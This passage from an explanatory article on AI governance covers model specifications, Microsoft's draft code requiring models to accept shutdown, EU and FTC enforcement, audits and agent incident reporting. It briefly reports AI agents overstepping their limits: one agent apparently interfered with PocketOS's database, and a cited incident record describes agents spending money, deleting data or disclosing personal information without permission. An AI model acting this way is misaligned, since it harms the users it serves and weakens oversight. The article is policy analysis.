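In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September. It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed the second rule would have left PocketOS's database alone. But according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

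A user probably couldn't sue just because a model departed from one of these documents, since they describe how models should behave but don't guarantee it. But the FTC can treat a specific false statement about data as deceptive, such as when a company says it deletes records within 30 days but keeps them for a year.

| Rule or statement | Status in December 2026 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
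| OpenAI's Model Spec | Company policy | How models behave in tests, but not how OpenAI uses the text in training |
| Microsoft's code | Draft | Very little until Microsoft adopts it |
| OpenAI's statement that it may log deleted memories for up to 30 days | Public statement that regulators could act on if it is false | Whether a memory still affects answers, but not whether the log has gone |
| Instinct's statement that it doesn't train models on Google Workspace data | Public statement that regulators could act on if it is false | Almost nothing without access to its systems |
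| Right to a copy of personal data under the GDPR | Binding law | Whether the company replies and what it sends |

If the AI Office opens proceedings under the amended AI Act and the company offers commitments to comply, the Office can make them binding and fine the company for breaking them. It must publish its decision. This power covers only duties under the Act, so the Office couldn't use it to enforce a general promise about memory.

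### Notices, audits and default settings

Critics of these laws argue that they produce notices nobody reads and slow down useful products. In a series of studies described in *Privacy Governance for Institutional Trust* (Martin, 2019), notices increased consumers' trust less than any other safeguard tested, which supports the first complaint. EU lawmakers have partly accepted the second, acknowledging in the Digital Omnibus on AI that complying with the AI Act was more burdensome than expected, largely because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

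The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR, but they are not yet law. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the wider package as a plan to save €5 billion by 2029. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports that they want to keep the current definition of personal data while simplifying the rules for training AI. The campaign group noyb objects to what it calls massive loopholes for AI (*AI*, 2026).

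Cutting rules could also remove ways of discovering abuses. The European Commission's original proposal would let companies refuse some data access requests made for purposes other than data protection. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the proposal would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. Letting companies refuse requests might also hinder research like the audits of ChatGPT's memory, which relied on data that users had obtained from OpenAI.

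Other safeguards don't depend on users reading anything, which is the strongest reply to the complaint about notices. In Martin's studies, telling people that a company was subject to audit increased their trust as much as telling them that it used anonymised data. But people may trust an audited company without knowing what the auditor checked. To confirm that deletion works, an auditor would need to delete test records and then search the provider's logs and backups for them. Audits can also go out of date when a product changes often, and a small provider might struggle to pay for repeated ones.

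Compulsory incident reports would reveal failures that individual users miss. The GDPR's 72-hour reporting rule covers breaches of personal data, but not an agent that books an unwanted restaurant table. Vogel cites a public record by the security firm Manifold of 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025. Half took at least 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11. Disclosures have risen quickly, with 42 in the latest four months, but the rise could reflect better reporting as well as more failures.

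Vogel wants companies to report failures and near misses as airlines do. But if they had to report every unwanted email, the serious cases would be hard to find, and companies might log less to avoid having anything to report. A rule limited to cases where agents spend money, delete data or disclose personal information without permission would be easier to apply.

Default settings fixed by law protect people who never open the settings page. A law could bar agents from sending emails or deleting files until the user allows it. The caterer would then have to allow emails herself, which would take a few seconds. Turning memory off by default would inconvenience some people more, such as the blind user who was tired of explaining that they couldn't see. Letting them turn memory on once and leave it on would solve most of that problem, but a rule that required consent in every conversation would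 bring it back.
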